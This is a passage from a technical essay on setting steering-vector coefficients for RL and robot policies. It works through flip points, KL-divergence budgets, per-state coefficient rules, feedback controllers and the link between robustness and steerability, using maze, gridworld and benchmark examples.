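Suppose a policy has 1,000 states, with margins spread evenly between 0 and 4, and a vector has a margin slope of 0.2 in all of them. The flip points are then spread evenly between 0 and 20, so F(α) = α/20. F rises in steps of 0.1 per cent, which are so small that its graph looks like a straight line. That line shows only how the flip points are distributed.

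The averaged curve cannot even distinguish a greedy agent from one that samples. Take the curve

share = 1 / (1 + exp(5 − α)).

The fraction of states where a policy chooses the new action can rise with α along an S-shaped curve centred on 5 for two different reasons. A greedy policy produces this curve if its flip points have an S-shaped cumulative distribution centred on 5. A policy that samples between two actions at T = 1 produces the same curve if every state has a margin of 5 and a slope of 1. Running one state repeatedly at α = 5 distinguishes the two, because the greedy policy always chooses the same action while the sampling policy chooses each action about half the time.

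F(α) also depends on how much weight each state gets. Schaul and colleagues leave this open and mention several possibilities, including the states an agent meets during training and a uniform weighting of all states. In a maze with 95 corridor squares and 5 junctions, all weighted equally, a vector that flips every junction and one that flips five corridor squares both give F = 0.05, but the first may send the mouse somewhere entirely different, while the second may leave it stuck against a wall. Junctions are therefore worth plotting separately from corridors, and flips to the intended action separately from all other flips.

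### What changes over an episode

A sweep holds the state fixed, but during an episode each flipped action takes the agent to a different state, and it soon meets states that unsteered runs rarely reach. Flip points measured on old trajectories are still correct for the old states but may be a poor guide to the new ones. Ying and colleagues ran into this problem with constant perturbations. An experimenter can deal with it by starting with a small α and, before each increase, running the agent, adding the states it visits to the sample, and measuring their flip points.

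A route usually depends on several choices. If a sampling agent takes the right action with probability 0.9 at each of ten junctions, it completes the route without a wrong turn 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), compared with 90 per cent at a probability of 0.99. Raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 requires about 2.4 more logits at every junction, or 12 more units of α if the slope is 0.2 and T = 1. The mazes of Mini and colleagues contain no loops, so there is only one direct route to each square and the mouse has to turn back after a wrong turn. A greedy agent needs only one flip if the desired route leaves the usual one at a single fork and steering doesn't change its other choices.

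That condition sets an upper limit on α. Suppose a greedy mouse needs α above 2 at one junction and above 6 at another. At a third junction, it goes the right way without steering but stops doing so once α reaches 5. No single coefficient takes it along the whole route, even though each junction has coefficients that work.

Intermediate coefficients can also trap an agent. For example, an unsteered mouse might go right on two neighbouring corridor squares, X and Y, where Y is to the right of X. If a vector that steers it left has a flip point of 7 on X and 3 on Y, then at any coefficient between 3 and 7 the mouse still goes right on X but goes left on Y, so it moves back and forth between the two squares.

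| α | Action on X | Action on Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 3 | right | right | The mouse passes through to the right |
| 3 to 7 | right | left | The mouse goes back and forth between X and Y |
| above 7 | left | left | The mouse leaves to the left |

In the middle range, a greedy policy without memory repeats the same two moves forever. An experimenter who tested only α = 5 would conclude that the vector breaks the policy, although a larger coefficient turns the mouse around as intended. Two flips can also cause this loop, for example if the unsteered mouse goes up on both squares and the vector flips X to "right" and Y to "left". A sampling agent eventually draws a different action and leaves the loop.

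A steered flip is more harmful than an occasional random action because it happens again each time the agent returns to the state. Schaul and colleagues point out that when an epsilon-greedy agent makes a random move, the next greedy action probably undoes most of its effect.

One remedy is to steer for only part of the run. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes such schedules for language models. The coefficient either stays constant for the first few tokens and then drops to zero, or declines linearly or exponentially. For a policy with one important fork, one could apply the vector only until the agent has passed the fork. In the gridworld of Poupart and colleagues, this would stop the agent from pushing against the edge in the top right corner, where the vector is no longer useful.

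### One coefficient for everything

The simplest way to set α is to try several values on one set of runs, keep the best, and test it on different runs. The chosen value will be too small for some states and too large for others.

*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much the best value can differ between groups of tasks. The study built steering vectors from the shift in the robot model π0.5's activations after reinforcement learning, then added them to the original model. The table gives success rates in per cent on three LIBERO benchmarks.

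| Benchmark | Unsteered | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 82.8 | 88.2 | 84.4 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| Object | 95.4 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| Spatial | 85.0 | 86.4 | 92.0 | 90.0 | 90.2 |

Of the four coefficients, 2 is the best for Object but the worst for Goal, where it lowers success by almost ten percentage points. The best single value across the three benchmarks is 1, which raises average success from 87.7 to 91.3 per cent. Choosing the best value for each benchmark would raise the average to 93.0 per cent, though some of that gain is due to chance because it comes from picking the highest of four results.

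π0.5 outputs continuous movements, so argmax flips cannot explain these differences. A policy with discrete actions has the same problem at a finer scale, with a different flip point in each state.

### A budget for the change in policy

Instead of fixing α, one can fix how far the policy may move. Poupart and colleagues use a KL divergence for this. In one state, with π for the unsteered policy and π_α for the steered one, it is

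KL = Σ_a π(a | s) ln [π(a | s) / π_α(a | s)].

It is zero at α = 0 and never negative, so its curve is flat at that point and for small α it grows with the square of α. Averaged over states, it is approximately

KL ≈ ½ α² vᵀFv.

F is the Fisher matrix of the action probabilities. To compute it, take the gradient of ln π(a | s) with respect to the activations, multiply this list of numbers by itself to form a table of all pairwise products, and average the tables over states and actions. The quantity vᵀFv is a single number, the average squared rate at which the log-probabilities of the chosen actions change as α grows. Setting the approximation equal to a budget ε and solving for α gives

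α = √(2ε / vᵀFv).

A case with two actions shows which states use up the budget. Let p be the rival's probability, g its margin slope, and T = 1. The log-odds rise by g per unit of α. The logarithm of p therefore rises at a rate of (1 − p)g, and the logarithm of 1 − p falls at a rate of pg. Squaring each rate and weighting it by the probability of its action gives

p(1 − p)²g² + (1 − p)p²g² = g² p(1 − p).

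This is the state's contribution to vᵀFv. It contains the same factor p(1 − p) as the steepness of the softmax S-curve. A tied state (p = 0.5) therefore uses about 25 times as much of the budget as a state with the same slope g and p = 0.01 or 0.99 (0.25g² against 0.0099g²).

Suppose the slope is 1 everywhere, and out of 100 states 10 are tied while in the other 90 the rival has a probability of 0.01. The tied states contribute 2.5 to the sum and the other 90 contribute 0.89, so the 10 tied states account for nearly three quarters of it. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives α ≈ 2.4. The tied states flip at any positive α, but the other 90 keep their greedy action because their margin of 4.6 is larger than α.

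In a policy where all 100 states are confident, the formula gives α ≈ 4.5. The exact divergence there is 0.59, almost six times the budget, because the divergence in a confident state soon grows much faster than α². Keeping the exact divergence at 0.1 requires α ≈ 2.7, which flips no states. Holding the first policy to the same exact divergence (α ≈ 2.2) flips 10% of its states. Equal budgets therefore make the overall change comparable across vectors or policies, but not the number of flips.

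The approximation worked well in the gridworld of Poupart and colleagues. They requested a divergence of 0.1 and measured 0.097 on average with Policy Gradient Steering. With LoRA, the average was 0.138, and the results varied widely between repetitions. In one repetition, the policy barely reacted to small changes along the fitted direction, so the denominator was close to zero and the formula gave an unreliable scale. The same can happen with a steering vector if the policy is confident in nearly all the states, or if the vector raises all the scores together.

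For chess, they calculated vᵀFv from the divergence measured at tiny coefficients of ±0.001, so they did not need the whole Fisher matrix. In case the approximation fails, they suggest measuring the divergence at the calculated α and reducing α until the divergence fits the budget, which takes only a few more runs of the network.

The KL budget doesn't work for a purely greedy agent. The KL divergence is zero inside the dead zone and infinite after a flip, because the steered policy then gives the original action zero probability. A DQN has no action probabilities unless someone chooses a temperature for its Q-values. For these agents it is more natural to limit F(α), for instance by choosing the largest α at which no more than 5 per cent of states have flipped.

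### A coefficient for each state

We can also use margins and slopes to calculate a separate coefficient for each state. If b is the desired action and the scores are linear in α, b ties with the greedy action at α = m_b / g_b. It must also overtake every other higher-scoring action, so the coefficient must exceed the largest of these ratios. In the three-action example, making U greedy requires a coefficient above 3.33 in state A and above 9 in state B. No coefficient makes R greedy in B, so this method cannot make every action greedy with every vector.

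With only two actions, a coefficient α chosen separately for each state can produce either action wherever the slope is not zero, if α may be negative. The experimenter would in effect be choosing the action. A random vector would work just as well, so success would not be evidence that the steering vector represents anything. With one coefficient for all states, the policy's own margins still determine which choices change first and which stay the same.

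One compromise is to steer each state with the smallest coefficient that flips its action, but leave the state unsteered if that coefficient would exceed a cap c. With two actions and linear scores, this rule flips exactly the states that a fixed coefficient of c would flip, and it pushes no state further than necessary. For a sampling agent, the action probabilities do not change in states that would need a coefficient above c. With more than two actions, the rule also avoids a second, unwanted flip, such as the one from R to U in state A.

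*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) compares rules of this kind on a small language model. It tests 160 configurations on training data, combining four thresholds for the classifier that switches steering on, four maximum strengths from 0.02 to 0.20, and ten variants of the rule, one of which uses a fixed strength. Ties in performance were broken in favor of configurations with fewer unintended changes, fewer interventions and smaller average strengths.

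The winner was a minimum-step rule with a cap of 0.20 and a guard that let the combined probability of answers A and B fall by at most 0.02. A push that changes the balance between A and B may also make a third output more likely. Flip points do not capture this risk, so the guard limits it. The winning cap and classifier threshold were both at the edge of the tested range, so a wider search might have found a better setting.

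Other rules adapt the strength without calculating a flip point. *One Token Can Be Enough* describes two from earlier work on language models. The first, Dynamic Activation Composition, compares the next-token probabilities with and without a strong trial push, and steers weakly where they hardly differ. In a policy, this rule would tend to give the smallest coefficients to states with distant flip points, because a push changes the probabilities least where the policy is confident. That protects confident choices, but a rule that aims to flip every state has to push hardest in those same states. The second, Adaptive Activation Steering, pushes harder when a probe gives the activations a low score for the desired concept. A low score does not imply a large margin between actions, so this coefficient may not match the flip point either.

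### Adjusting the coefficient by feedback

A controller can also adjust the steering during the run, based on what the agent is doing. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, did this with a policy that flies eight simulated quadrotors past obstacles to their goals. They treat steering as a problem of control over time because an edit to the activations affects future observations as well as the current action.

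Their method first trains a sparse autoencoder on the policy's activations and selects the features most closely correlated with the behaviour of interest, such as speed. At every step, a second network multiplies each selected feature by one number and adds a second number to the result. PPO trains this network with a reward for the new behaviour and a penalty for crashes, while the original policy's weights stay fixed.

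For comparison, they list steering with a fixed vector and a single α, which applies the same push whether a quadrotor is in open space or about to hit something. Their controller can react to the difference, and it also receives its own previous edit as an input. It needs a simulator, a reward and further training, which a simple steering vector does not. The controller is in effect a second policy that acts through the first, so it too can come close to choosing the actions itself. The quadrotors' outputs are continuous rotor thrusts, so the experiments do not show how such a controller handles flip points.

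Feedback can also be used within a single run of a network. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats the layers of a language model as time steps. The error at each layer is the difference between the average activations for the desired behaviour and for the present one. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of this error, a method known as proportional control. Nguyen and colleagues prove that proportional control generally leaves some of the error uncorrected when a disturbance persists. They add an integral term, which accumulates past errors until the remaining error disappears, and a derivative term, which responds to changes in the error and limits overshoot.

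Experiments on a pretrained model and a random 150-layer network measured how much of the initial error remained from layer to layer. With proportional control, the error levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term removed the remaining error after a large overshoot, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot. But the error is measured against target activations, so reducing it does not guarantee that the margin between two actions changes sign.

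Suppose a mouse with a greedy policy keeps returning to the same junction, where its action flips from "right" to "left" at α = 2.5, and the experimenter wants it to go left on 30 per cent of its visits. No fixed coefficient achieves this. A controller with only an integral term could instead use feedback from each visit to adjust α, adding 0.1 × (0.3 − x), where x is 1 if the mouse went left and 0 if it went right.

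Each "right" then raises α by 0.03 and each "left" lowers it by 0.07. Starting from zero, α needs 84 visits to cross the dead zone, and the mouse's behaviour does not change until then. After that, α moves back and forth across the flip point near 2.5, and the mouse goes left on three visits out of ten. Making each adjustment ten times as large shortens the wait to nine visits, but α then swings by up to 0.7 from one visit to the next. If the mouse moves on to a junction with a flip point of 9, a coefficient near 2.5 has no effect there, and the controller has to raise α all over again.

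### Robustness against steerability

A wide margin makes an action harder to change, which suggests a policy that withstands noise and attacks also resists steering. This holds exactly for a linear output layer if training doubles the distance to every boundary between actions without changing the angles between the steering vector and the shortest paths to those boundaries. Both the smallest successful attack on that layer and every flip point then double in size.

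However, the angles may also change, and attackers usually alter the observation rather than the hidden layer. Training could make the early layers less sensitive to small pixel changes without changing the later margins and slopes. The policy would then be harder to attack through its observations but just as easy to steer at the last hidden layer. Wider margins also don't necessarily make a policy harder to steer, since scaling up the whole output layer widens them without moving any flip point.

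The existing evidence, from policy churn and from CAMP, covers only the robustness side of the argument, because neither set of experiments involved steering. A direct test would be to train pairs of agents that differ only in whether a gap-widening rule was used, build a steering vector for each in the same way, and then measure, in the same states, the flip points and the smallest change to the observation that flips the action.

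If all the flip points doubled, the user could compensate by doubling α, and with linear scores the agent would then choose the same action in every state as before. Steering becomes harder if training moves the flip points apart, because a single coefficient must be large enough to change the action at every junction on the route where it should change, and small enough not to change it elsewhere. The proposed test should therefore compare the spread of the flip points between the two agents as well as their median.
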